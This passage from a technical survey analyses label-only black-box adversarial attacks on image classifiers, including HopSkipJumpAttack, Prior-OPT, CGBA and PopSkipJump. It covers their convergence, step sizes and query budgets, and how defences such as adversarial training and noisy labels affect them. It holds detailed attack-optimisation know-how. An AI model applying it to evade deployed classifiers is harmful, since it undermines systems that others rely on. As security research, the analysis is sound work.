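The prior should lose value as an attack proceeds. The theorem describes one step from one point, but an attack takes many steps, and each uses up some of the information the surrogate provides. Once the ray has turned as far as it usefully can in the directions that the surrogate shares with the target, the remaining gradient lies mostly in directions that the surrogate misses. Ma and colleagues ran targeted attacks on GC ViT using only priors and no random directions. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the sign-based version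 stopped improving after a few thousand queries, at a distance of 51. With both surrogates, it stopped at 38. Sign-OPT, which uses no prior, reached 13 after 20,000 queries.

The extra queries for the prior can't be the only cause, however. Prior-Sign-OPT uses one query for the prior, like any other direction, and differs from the Sign-OPT baseline in just one of its 200 directions. With the ResNet-50 prior, it also ended worse on ViT, at 4.85. Either the prior led it along a path to a poorer minimum, or the difference is due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the published tables give only means. Other results show that the path matters. On Inception-v4, starting from a PGD attack on the surrogate more than halved Prior-OPT's distance at 1,000 queries, but the attack ended at 4.55 instead of 4.03. The two runs differed only in their starting direction.

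The same early lead and late deficit appear under the l-infinity distance. On ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.302, but behind after 10,000, with 0.106 against 0.064. On CIFAR-10, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best of all the attacks tested, although by Theorem 3.3 a single prior can improve Prior-Sign-OPT's cosine there by at most about 5%. An attack's advantage in the accuracy of one estimate therefore predicts its final ranking poorly.

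Targeted attacks show the largest deficit. These are the mean distances on ViT after 20,000 queries:

| Surrogates | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 7.5 | 12.7 |

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT becomes slower relative to Sign-OPT as the number of queries grows. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT has made about as much progress after 5,000 queries as Sign-OPT made after 4,800, but after 20,000 it has only matched Sign-OPT at about 11,600. Ma and colleagues suggest that the priors are poor in targeted attacks, so Prior-OPT's binary searches use more queries than they save. However, a constant number of extra queries per step would slow the attack by a constant factor, which would not explain why the slowdown grows. The binary searches may be getting longer as the slopes shrink, or the attack may be settling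 into a poorer minimum. Recording the length of each search and α at each step would distinguish between these two explanations.

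## How a better estimate changes convergence

A more accurate estimate is useful only if it gets the attack closer to the original image. For a flat boundary, we can calculate exactly how accuracy affects distance. Real attacks depart from this idealised result, but it helps to explain step sizes, query schedules and momentum.

### From accuracy to distance

Let h be the shortest possible distance to the boundary, and let c be h divided by the current distance. (Earlier, c measured how far a point lay off the boundary. Here it equals cos ω, where ω is the angle between the ray and the normal.) Let v be the direction from the original image to the current point and n the boundary normal, both of length 1. Then

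n = c·v + √(1−c²)·w,

where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. Turning the ray towards w shortens it fastest. The attacker has an estimate e of w, also of length 1 and perpendicular to v, and the cosine between e and w is γ.

Suppose the attacker finds the best point in the plane that contains v and e. The part of n in that plane is c·v + γ√(1−c²)·e, and its squared length is c² + γ²(1−c²). As with the subspaces discussed earlier, the nearest boundary point in the plane lies at distance h divided by the length of this projection. Therefore

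(new c)² = c² + γ²(1−c²), or equivalently 1 − (new c)² = (1−c²)(1−γ²).

So each step multiplies 1 − c² by 1 − γ². Reducing the distance from 20 times the shortest distance to 1.25 times raises c from 0.05 to 0.8, which lowers 1 − c² from 0.9975 to 0.36. With 200 probes per step, the accuracy formula of Ma and colleagues gives γ² = 0.042 on a CIFAR-10 image, so this reduction takes about 24 steps, or 4,800 probes. On a 224 by 224 image, γ² is 0.00085, and the same reduction takes about 1,200 steps, or 240,000 probes.

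Since γ² is about 2q/(πd), many small steps with N probes in total multiply 1 − c² by roughly

exp(−K), where K = 2N/(πd).

If the attack started from very far away and is still far from the minimum, its distance after N probes simplifies to about h·√(πd/(2N)), so four times as many probes halve the distance.

Convergence depends on the square of γ, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, so an estimator that doubles the cosine needs only a quarter of the probes. Using labels instead of exact slopes reduces γ² by 36%, which, far from the minimum, makes the distance about 25% larger for the same number of probes.

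### More accurate steps or more steps?

An attacker with a fixed number of queries can make a few accurate estimates or many rough ones. On a flat boundary the choice hardly matters, because only the total number of probes appears in K. The table shows how many queries it takes to get from 20 times the shortest distance to 1.25 times. The "with searches" columns add 20 queries per step to find the new boundary point.

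| Probes per step | CIFAR-10, probes only | CIFAR-10, with searches | 224 by 224, probes only | 224 by 224, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,800 | 9,500 | 234,000 | 469,000 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 5,800 | 240,000 | 287,000 |
| 200 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 240,000 | 264,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,400 | 4,500 | 240,000 | 245,000 |

The fixed query overhead of each step makes small batches less efficient, but above about 100 probes the effect is modest. Curvature favours smaller batches. On a curved boundary the normal changes as the point moves, so an attacker who uses 1,000 probes on one estimate may get an accurate normal that is out of date after one step. The best batch size therefore depends on how quickly the normal turns, which the flat model can't predict.

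### HopSkipJumpAttack's results

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with Boundary Attack and OPT, using 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. These are some of the median l2 distances:

| Setting | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
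| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| | 5,000 | 5.45 | 3.76 | 1.67 |
| | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |

HopSkipJumpAttack leads in every comparison, but on MNIST its lead over Boundary Attack is almost gone by 20,000 queries. Both attacks are probably near a minimum by then, and a better estimator can't help much once an attack has converged. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack is still improving after 25,000 queries.

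HopSkipJumpAttack's lead over Boundary Attack was larger under the l-infinity distance. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack kept every pixel change within 8/255 for about 70% of images. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

### Testing the flat model

The untargeted ImageNet medians can be used to test the flat model. If the attack starts infinitely far away and uses every query as a probe, the model predicts the remaining distance as a multiple of the shortest distance. Dividing the measured median by that multiple gives the shortest distance the model implies.

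| Queries | Measured median | Predicted multiple of the shortest distance | Implied shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 15.4 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 6.9 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.24 |

The implied distance in the last column falls by more than half, whereas it would be constant if the model were right. The measured distance shrinks by factors of 4.2 and 2.7 between the rows, but under the model it could shrink by at most √5 (about 2.2) and 2.

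These limits hold for any d, so a smaller effective dimension can't make the model fit. A nearer starting point can't either, because it would make the predicted factors even smaller. Start-up queries could explain the first drop only if they made up about three quarters of the first 1,000 queries, and the second drop would still be too steep for the model.

The most likely explanation is that the boundary isn't one flat surface. Brendel and colleagues reported a median for Boundary Attack at convergence on a ResNet-50 that converts to an l2 distance of about 0.12. This suggests that HopSkipJumpAttack was still at about 80 times the shortest distance after 1,000 queries and 7 times after 20,000, though the comparison is rough because the median comes from other images. HopSkipJumpAttack is well behind the flat model's prediction at first, then catches up. This would happen if the stretch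 of boundary near the starting point, extended as a flat surface, passed much further from the original image than the nearest stretch does. The attack would then find nearer stretches as it moved.

The flat model is useful for comparing estimators at the same point and for seeing how dimension and batch size trade off, but it is poor at predicting how many queries a whole attack will need.

### Step sizes in HopSkipJumpAttack

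The best point in the plane also determines the best step. If the attacker moves from the current point along e and then returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original image, the best step length is

(current distance) · γ · tan ω.

An attacker doesn't know γ or ω, but far from the minimum the best step can be approximated without them. If the attack started very far away, c² is roughly the sum of the squared cosines of the estimates so far. With equal batches, this sum is tγ² after t rounds, and tan ω is about 1/c, so the best step is the current distance divided by √t.

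HopSkipJumpAttack starts its search in round t with exactly this step. Because its batches grow as √t, the best step is about 1.22 times as long, but on a flat boundary the shorter step loses only about 2% of the possible progress in c. Chen and colleagues arrived at their rule through a convergence theorem, but the flat model explains why the rule works even when d and the estimate's accuracy are unknown.

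After choosing this step, HopSkipJumpAttack halves it until the attack succeeds at the new point. It would never need to halve the step on a flat boundary, because even an inaccurate estimate points into the region where the attack succeeds. Frequent halving is therefore a sign of a curved boundary, a point too far from the boundary, or clipping at the limits of the pixel range. An evaluator can log the number of halvings without extra queries.

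Halving a step until it succeeds can still leave it too long. On a flat boundary, a step more than about twice the best length leaves the attack further from the original image than before. If the step always equals the current distance and each round uses 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, the attack stalls at about three times the shortest distance, where the gain from the estimate's useful part balances the loss from its random part. With growing batches, the stalling point falls to about 1.5 times the shortest distance at round 40.

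In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare seven step-size rules on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, all with halving:

| Initial step | Result |
|---|---|
| current distance ÷ √t | best |
| current distance ÷ t | slightly slower |
| current distance, no decay | slightly slower |
| grid search for the step giving the smallest distance | slower at first, then a comparable rate |
| constant 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0 | worse |

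The results agree with the flat model about which rule is best. Dividing by t shrinks the steps too soon, and a constant step can't suit both the early and the late rounds. Keeping the step constant did less harm than the model suggests, perhaps because halving on a curved boundary shortens some of the overlong steps. The grid search, which is close to the search for the best point in the plane, gained nothing overall because a rule that needs no extra queries already gave nearly the right step.

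### Growing batches

On a flat boundary, HopSkipJumpAttack's growing batches (100√t probes in round t) do not increase progress per probe, but they reduce the share of queries used for binary search and step tests. Suppose each round on a 224 by 224 image takes 26 queries for binary search and one to test the step. With 20,000 queries, constant batches of 100 would allow about 157 rounds, and 21% of the queries would go to binary search and step tests. Growing batches would allow about 42 rounds and reduce that share to 6%.

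### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The convergence theorem behind the step rule concerns an attacker who knows the exact gradient of S. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues assumes a classifier with two classes, a margin function whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and a gradient that never gets close to zero on the boundary. The step in round t is the current distance divided by t^a, with a strictly between ½ and 1. Then, for some constant C,

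1 − cos ω ≤ C·t^(a−1).

The ray therefore ends up perpendicular to the boundary, so the final point is stationary, meaning that small movements along the boundary don't change the distance to first order. That point may be a local minimum rather than the nearest adversarial example.

The proof tracks the squared distance from round to round. Writing η for t^(−a), each round multiplies it by at most about

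1 − C₁·η·(1 − cos²ω)/cos ω + C₂·η².

The distance can't fall to zero, because the original image is a positive distance from the boundary. If the η² terms have a finite sum, the sum of η·(1 − cos²ω)/cos ω must also be finite. But the η terms have an infinite sum, so 1 − cos ω must come arbitrarily close to zero.

The last step of the proof is weaker because it relies on each term eventually being smaller than 1/t. A finite sum guarantees this if the terms shrink steadily, but not in general. Without this claim, the same argument still gives the stated rate for the best round so far.

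The bound is tightest for a close to ½, which suggests the step size that HopSkipJumpAttack uses, where a is exactly ½. The theorem excludes that value because η² is then 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite.

The theorem also leaves out the main difficulty of a label-only attack, because it assumes exact gradients. These need no probes, so the bound doesn't depend on d or the number of probes. On a flat boundary, an exact gradient would let an attacker reach the nearest point in one well-chosen step. The theorem's slow rate comes from its fixed step schedule and from curvature, and it can't be used to predict how many queries an attack needs.

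### GeoDA and the allocation of queries

GeoDA instead places each new point along the estimated normal from the original image, so the old direction has no influence on the new one. On a flat boundary, the new distance is h/γ, where γ is now the cosine between the estimate and the whole normal. The final distance therefore depends only on the last estimate, so how the budget is divided matters a great deal.

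With 5,000 probes on a 224 by 224 image, GeoDA would reach 6.9 times the shortest distance if it used them all for a single estimate, the same as the plane search. If it split them into ten rounds of 500, it would reach only 21.7 times the shortest distance, because it would discard the estimates made with nine tenths of the probes.

The attack needs several rounds because the decision boundary is curved. The normal at a boundary point far from the original image doesn't point exactly along the shortest route from the image to the boundary, and estimating it again from a nearer point corrects this. Early estimates only need to be accurate enough to reach a useful point for the next estimate. Rahmati and colleagues therefore calculate the number of queries for each round before the attack starts, using their error bound, which falls as one over the square root of the number of probes.

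A simple version of the calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a fraction λ of each round's error carries over to the next. With N_t probes in round t of T, the attacker then minimises

λ^(T−1)/√N₁ + … + λ/√N_(T−1) + 1/√N_T

for a fixed total. The solution multiplies the number of probes by λ^(−2/3) from one round to the next. For λ = ½ that is a factor of 1.59, so 1,000 probes over five rounds divide into about 65, 103, 163, 259 and 410.

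GeoDA's update can even increase the distance from the original image. For a 224 by 224 image with the current boundary point at 20 times the shortest distance, a gradient estimate from 200 probes has γ = 0.029. Following that estimate from the original image leads to a boundary point at 34 times the shortest distance, while combining it with the current direction reduces the distance to 17.3 times the shortest.

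### Searching a plane along a semicircle

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) combines the current direction with the estimated normal by searching directly for the best point in the plane they span. It searches along a semicircle in that plane whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original as the current point, so the search can't increase the distance.

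The semicircle works because of a fact from school geometry: any point on it sees the two ends of the diameter at a right angle. A flat boundary through the current point therefore crosses the semicircle at the foot of the perpendicular from the original image, which is the nearest boundary point in the plane. The attack finds this crossing in two stages:

1. Query points on the semicircle at angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on from the current direction, until the attack fails.
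2. Bisect the angle between that point and the current boundary point until the crossing is precise enough.

In the flat model, the tangent of the best angle is γ·tan ω. At 20 times the shortest distance, with 200 probes, the best angle is about 76° on a CIFAR-10 image and 30° on a 224 by 224 image. The first step shortens the distance by 76% on the small image and 13% on the large one. CGBA doesn't need to know γ, because it uses the labels along the semicircle to decide how far to follow the estimate.

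The crossing may be far from the best point when the boundary curves strongly, which Reza and colleagues find is more common in targeted attacks. Their variant CGBA-H tries half the angle to the estimated normal, then a quarter, and so on until the attack succeeds. It then searches straight towards the original image. For targeted attacks, they also try several images of the target class and start from the one whose direction gives the closest boundary point.

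Tangent Attack changes where the binary search starts. It constructs a virtual hemisphere around the current boundary point, on the side where the attack succeeds, and moves to the point where a line from the original image is tangent to it. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) proves that this tangent point is optimal within the hemisphere. A generalised version replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid.

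Tangent Attack should improve only slightly on HopSkipJumpAttack when the gradient estimate is noisy. In high dimensions, a noisy estimate is almost perpendicular to the current direction. If both attacks then take a step of 0.2 times the current distance, HopSkipJumpAttack turns the ray by 11.3° and Tangent Attack by 11.5°. With a step of 0.7 times the distance, the angles are 35° and 44°. Any difference should therefore appear mainly in the early rounds, when steps are larger relative to the distance.

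Xu and colleagues' measurements on Inception-v4 fit this. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, Tangent Attack reached a mean distance of 11.69 and HopSkipJumpAttack 11.65. In targeted attacks, Tangent Attack was well ahead after 2,000 queries (62.0 against 79.0), but by 20,000 the gap had narrowed to 17.3 against 19.5. CGBA-H shows a similar pattern against QEBA, which also samples from a subspace but keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's steps. In both kinds of attack, CGBA-H was slightly ahead after 2,000 queries but behind at the end. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the plane search, but they give no sign that it brings a lasting advantage.

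### Momentum: ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT

All these attacks choose the next step from the latest estimate alone. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, carries information forward in a second direction, m, that accumulates past gradients. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way of speeding up the minimisation of smooth functions, to the ray distance g(θ). Both θ and m start at the same direction, and each round has three steps:

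1. Form a lookahead direction between the two, (1−α)·θ + α·m.
2. Estimate the gradient of g there, using Sign-OPT's combined direction and the measured slope of g along it.
3. Move θ from the lookahead direction, and m from its old value, using differently scaled versions of this estimate.

The attack recomputes the weight α every round from the accuracy of the estimate and a second quantity that shrinks as the attack proceeds.

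The attack scales the gradient estimate differently for θ and for the accumulated direction m. For θ, it uses the slope times the combined direction, which is the projection of the true gradient onto that direction. This step is safe, but the estimate is biased because on average it equals the true gradient multiplied by E[γ²]. Errors that always shorten the gradient would distort m, so for m the attack divides the estimate by E[γ²] to make it correct on average. The accuracy formula gives E[γ²] in advance. With q = 200, this division multiplies the estimate by 24 on a CIFAR-10 image and by 1,179 on a 224 by 224 image.

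The rescaling makes the estimate unbiased but not more accurate, because it also multiplies the noise. The mean squared length of the result is 24 or 1,179 times that of the true gradient, so ARS-OPT has to move m in small steps. A coefficient ζ in its step size can be at most E[γ²]²/L, where L bounds how quickly the gradient of g changes.

The lookahead also requires extra queries. Sign-OPT already has the value of g at its current direction when it starts an estimate, while ARS-OPT needs a new binary search at the lookahead direction and another for the slope. However, ARS-OPT uses a fixed step size and needs no line search.

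### The convergence rate

Theorem 4.2 of Xu and colleagues bounds the gap between the current value of g and its minimum, for an idealised version of the algorithm and a g that is smooth and convex. Writing b for a positive constant that the attacker chooses at the start, θ* for the best direction and ζ_t for the coefficient ζ in round t:

E[gap after T rounds · (1 + (√b/2)·(√ζ₀ + … + √ζ_(T−1)))²] ≤ initial gap + (b/2)·‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

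If ζ stays constant, the gap shrinks as 1/T². For Sign-OPT, Xu and colleagues give a rate of (ln T)/T. The 1/T² rate is much better, but only after a large number of rounds.

Since √ζ is E[γ²]/√L, the sum in the bound is proportional to T·E[γ²], which is again K = 2N/(πd). Choosing b as favourably as possible, the theorem guarantees at most that

gap ≤ initial gap / (1 + K²/4).

Halving the gap requires K = 2, which takes πd probes, where d is the number of input dimensions. That is about 9,700 probes for a CIFAR-10 image and 473,000 for a 224 by 224 image. With 10,000 probes on the larger image, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.04%.

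If the search never moves further from the best direction than it started, a standard argument for descent without momentum, using the same projected estimates, gives a factor of up to 1 + K/4. When K is below 1, K² is smaller than K, so momentum has the weaker guarantee until the attack has used about 4,800 probes on a CIFAR-10 image or 236,000 on a 224 by 224 image. Both guarantees are worst-case bounds, and momentum may help much earlier in practice, but the 1/T² rate can't explain a gain on ImageNet within 10,000 queries.

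PARS-OPT measures the slope along each surrogate prior, as Prior-OPT does, and enlarges only the part of the estimate that comes from random directions. Its ζ rises with the share of the squared gradient that the priors capture. If one prior captures a tenth of it on a 224 by 224 image, E[γ²] rises about 119-fold, but √ζ, which determines the number of rounds in the bound, rises only about 11-fold. The noise in the enlarged random part still limits how fast m can move.

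PARS-OPT is based on PARS, an algorithm for attackers who can see scores, described in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021). PARS estimates the quality of the prior at the current point, computes a tentative lookahead point, and estimates the quality again there. PARS-OPT estimates it only once, at the current direction, probably because every slope requires a binary search when only labels are available.

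### The ray distance is not convex

A function is convex if its value at any point between two others is no higher than the straight line joining their values. The ray distance g can't be convex unless it is constant, because it depends only on the direction of θ.

To see why, take any two directions a and b. For a small enough ε, the vector a′ = a − εb is close to a, and a is the sum of a′ and εb. For any weight μ between 0 and 1,

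a = (1−μ)·[a′/(1−μ)] + μ·[εb/μ].

Rescaling a vector doesn't change g, so convexity would require g(a) ≤ (1−μ)·g(a′) + μ·g(b) for every μ. If g(a′) is finite, letting μ approach 1 gives g(a) ≤ g(b). Swapping a and b gives the reverse inequality, so g(a) and g(b) must be equal.

Convexity fails in the two-dimensional example used earlier for OPT. The attack succeeds where 0.6a + 0.8b is greater than 3, with a and b now the two input values. The ray through (14, −8) meets the boundary at distance 24.2, and the ray through (0.316, 0.421) meets it at distance 3. The point (1, 0) lies 95% of the way from the first point to the second, so convexity would require its ray distance to be at most 0.05 × 24.2 + 0.95 × 3, or about 4.06, but the actual distance is 5.

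The problem remains close to the minimum. If g is smooth, it curves downwards in some direction wherever its gradient is nonzero. The convexity assumption of Theorem 4.2 therefore fails for every attack that still has something to optimise, so the theorem doesn't prove that ARS-OPT reaches the best direction or achieves the 1/T² rate. Convexity is also an idealisation for the score-based PARS, but the objective there need not be constant along rays, so this argument doesn't rule out convexity in that case.

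The analysis still has some explanatory value if the length of θ can't vary freely. Let the best direction θ* have length 1, and consider only vectors θ* + z with z perpendicular to θ*. For a flat boundary, the ray distance is then

g = h·√(1 + ‖z‖²),

which is convex. Near a minimum, an attack that moves mostly sideways behaves approximately as if it were minimising such a bowl. The theorem then explains why the estimate for m has to be unbiased, why its noise limits the step, and how q, d and the quality of the priors enter the speed.

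Nesterov's momentum method helps most in long, narrow valleys, where plain descent crosses from side to side and makes little progress along the floor. The bowl of a flat boundary is equally steep in every direction, so momentum has little to improve there. A gain would have to come from a boundary that curves much more in some directions than in others, and would then depend on the model. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT did beat Sign-OPT on Swin Transformer (7.21 against 9.90, lower is better), but not on Inception-v4 (9.30 against 8.79).

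## What defences do to the estimate

Most of the results so far come from undefended models. On a defended model, a label-only attack can fail for two very different reasons. The nearest adversarial examples may really be further away, or the defence may have corrupted the answers from which the attack learns. Which one is likelier depends on what the defence changes:

| What the defence changes | Example | Step that suffers | Plot of distance against queries |
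|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | adversarial training | none directly | levels off at a larger distance |
| Gradients or scores, but not labels | defensive distillation | none | looks much as it would without the defence |
| Reliability of labels | random noise on the input | binary search, then the probes | stalls early |
| Access to the model | detector of similar queries | whichever step is under way | stops abruptly |

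### Adversarial training

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The labels stay reliable, so binary search and the signed average still work, but there are fewer adversarial examples close to the images for the attack to find.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on three defences in 2019, using MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. On an adversarially trained model, it succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, at an l-infinity distance of 0.3. BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, succeeded on 7.4%. BIM probably did worse because it was a weak attack here, not because the defence hid gradients, as such a result would normally suggest. HopSkipJumpAttack left the model with an accuracy of 87.58%, close to what the best white-box attacks had achieved.

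*BlackboxBench* ran targeted attacks on ImageNet with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training cut success rates sharply compared with an undefended ResNet-50, while the number of queries per success stayed about the same. This is consistent with adversarial training moving the decision boundary but leaving the gradient estimator working. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the query counts cover only successful attacks and so exclude images whose adversarial examples moved beyond the l-infinity limit.

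In that test, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, under both adversarial training and random input noise. QEBA, PSBA and the learned-projection attack NonLinear-BA reached success rates of about 40%. SFA and RayS, two random-search attacks that estimate no gradient, exceeded 70% against every defence. Random search also tends to do better under a fixed l-infinity limit when there is no defence, so these results alone don't show that defences make gradient estimates worse.

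A comparison in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* supports this more cautious reading. These are success rates for untargeted l-infinity attacks with 1,000 queries, on 200 images per model:

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarially trained WideResNet, ImageNet | Adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 20.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
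| TtBA (estimates the normal) | 32.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| RayS (searches sign directions) | 89.5% | 44.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA (searches sign directions) | 93.5% | 45.0% | 20.0% |

RayS succeeds about four times as often as HopSkipJumpAttack on both ImageNet models. Because the gap also appears on the model without adversarial training, that training can't be its cause. TtBA's success rate fell far more than the others', perhaps because it makes most of its progress late and 1,000 queries were too few on the harder model. The two ImageNet models also differ in architecture, so the comparison is rough.

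Adversarial training weakens priors from surrogate models. In *BlackboxBench*, adversarial examples transferred very poorly between normally and adversarially trained networks. With one standard transfer attack, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt rather than the normally trained ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the target. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT therefore depend on how similar the surrogate's training is to the target's, as well as on the surrogate's architecture.

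### Defences that leave the labels alone

Defensive distillation, a gradient-hiding defence, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities. On a distilled MNIST model, Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000, at an l-infinity distance of 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, the attack matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

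Newer defences of this kind alter the scores the model returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) chooses output probabilities whose gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. The defence targets only attacks that use scores. AAA, an earlier defence, also changes scores and keeps the label, and *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found it ineffective against two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10.

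Neither defence could have worked against label-only attacks. Every input gets the same label with or without either defence, so a label-only attack with the same random seed sends exactly the same queries and ends at the same point. This also limits the protection either defence can offer against attackers who see scores, since they can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack.

Preprocessing can remove the gradient altogether. Chen and colleagues built an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel into 0 or 1 and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. They tried two thresholds for the rounding:

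- At 0.1, HopSkipJumpAttack got about 96% of images within an l2 distance of 3 in 1,000 queries. Switching on a black pixel takes a change of just 0.1, so a distance of 2.8 is enough to switch on all 784 pixels of a black image.
- At 0.5, it reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and 99% of images were within that distance after 25,000. Boundary Attack was still at a median of 5 after 25,000. More than 91% of MNIST pixels need a change of at least 0.4 to flip at this threshold, and a distance of 3 can flip at most 56 of those.

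The margin function S of this classifier is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists. The attack still works because the boundary has an orientation. At a typical boundary point, one pixel is at its threshold, and the label of a nearby probe depends on which way the probe moves that pixel. The signed average therefore tends to point along that pixel's axis.

### Why noisy labels break binary search first

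Some classifiers give different labels for the same input. They may add random noise to the image, switch off random parts of the network, or crop the image at random. The decision boundary is then the surface where the attack is equally likely to succeed or fail.

In the binary search from the first section, the misclassified input lies at distance 8 and the true crossing at 2.9. If noise reverses the second answer, the attack appears to succeed at distance 2, and the search continues between 0 and 2. The attack fails everywhere in that range, so every later query returns "fails" and the search ends at distance 2, which is 0.9 short of the boundary.

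This causes two problems. First, the attack reports an adversarial example at distance 2 that doesn't exist, so noise can make an attack look better than it is. Second, all the probes land on the same side of the boundary. Their labels would be identical without noise, which would reveal the problem, but noise changes a few labels at random and the attack computes a direction from those random changes.

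One wrong answer is enough to ruin a search, which takes 15 queries on an MNIST image. If 5% of the answers are wrong, 54% of searches contain at least one error. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the effect on 500 images by replacing a share of an MNIST classifier's labels with other labels chosen at random. It also tested sending every query three times and taking the majority answer.

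| Replaced labels | Attack | Searches with an error (calculated) | Median distance | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0% | 0.61 | 12,844 |
| 5% | HopSkipJumpAttack | 54% | 2.16 | 13,333 |
| 5% | the same, three votes | 10% | 0.75 | 42,009 |
| 5% | PopSkipJump | | 0.63 | 17,856 |
| 10% | HopSkipJumpAttack | 79% | 3.67 | 13,108 |
| 10% | the same, three votes | 35% | 1.32 | 40,813 |
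| 10% | PopSkipJump | | 0.65 | 17,931 |

For HopSkipJumpAttack, the measured distance rises steadily with the calculated share of failed searches. The calculated shares are somewhat too high, because a random replacement for an incorrect label is usually still incorrect. The paper's main text gives these distances divided by 100, so the ratios are safer to use than the absolute values. Boundary Attack did much worse. Its distance rose from 0.46 without noise to 15.58 with 5% of labels replaced, and three votes didn't help.

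The probes tolerate noise far better than the search does. If a share ν of the answers is wrong, the useful part of the signed average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ν, while the random part stays the same. The number of probes needed for a given cosine therefore grows by

1/(1 − 2ν)²,

which is 1.23 at 5% noise and 1.56 at 10%. An evaluator who wants to repeat queries should therefore repeat those in the search and leave the probes alone. With nine votes per search query, only about 1% of searches would contain an error at 10% noise, and each search would take 135 queries instead of 15. Three votes on everything triples the whole budget and still leaves 35% of searches with an error.

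Voting works less well when the noise comes from a randomised model than when the error rate is fixed. A randomised model's answers approach a coin toss near the boundary, so no reasonable number of votes can settle the last few steps of the binary search.

### How PopSkipJump models the noise

PopSkipJump replaces binary search with a statistical fit. It assumes that, along the line from the misclassified point (x = 0) to the original image (x = 1), the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve:

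P(correct label) = ν + (1 − 2ν)·σ(κ(x − z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−4t)).

Here z is the position of the boundary, κ is the steepness of the transition, and ν is the error rate that remains far from the boundary. A deterministic classifier has ν = 0 and infinite κ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the true probabilities along such lines and found this shape for almost every image they checked.

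Each round then works as follows:

1. Start with a range of plausible values for z, κ and ν.
2. Query the point whose answer should reveal most about them, and update the range.
3. After every ten queries, calculate how many probes the next gradient estimate would need to match HopSkipJumpAttack's expected cosine on a noise-free classifier.
4. Stop the search once ten more search queries would change that number by ten or less.
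5. Send that many probes from the estimated boundary point and take a step along the signed average.

The calculation in step 3 uses the formula

γ ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(q·α²)),

where α measures how strongly a probe's label depends on its movement along the normal. For a sharp boundary and a point exactly on it, α is (1 − 2ν)·√(2/π). With ν = 0 and q much smaller than d, this gives the same accuracy as the formula for noise-free labels.

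At 5% noise, PopSkipJump used 25% more queries than without noise, close to the 23% increase the formula predicts for the probes. At 10% noise, it used only 26% more, although the formula predicts 56%. The replacement labels probably explain part of this difference, since they cause fewer wrong answers than the nominal rate implies.

A gradual transition requires many more probes than a fixed error rate. If the probes stay well inside the zone where both answers are common, α is proportional to κ times the probe radius, so halving the radius quadruples the number of probes needed. HopSkipJumpAttack's radius of D/d, where D is the distance from the original image, is so small that it is about the worst possible choice here. PopSkipJump uses √d·D/100, which on a CIFAR-10 image is 0.55D, about 1,700 times larger.

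Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a typical κ of about 1 for a classifier that draws its label at random according to its output probabilities. On a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient estimate would then need roughly 1,600 times as many probes as for a deterministic classifier with PopSkipJump's radius, and about 5 billion times as many with HopSkipJumpAttack's. A steeper transition reduces both factors in proportion to κ². In their experiments, the attack could take a million queries per image at high noise levels.

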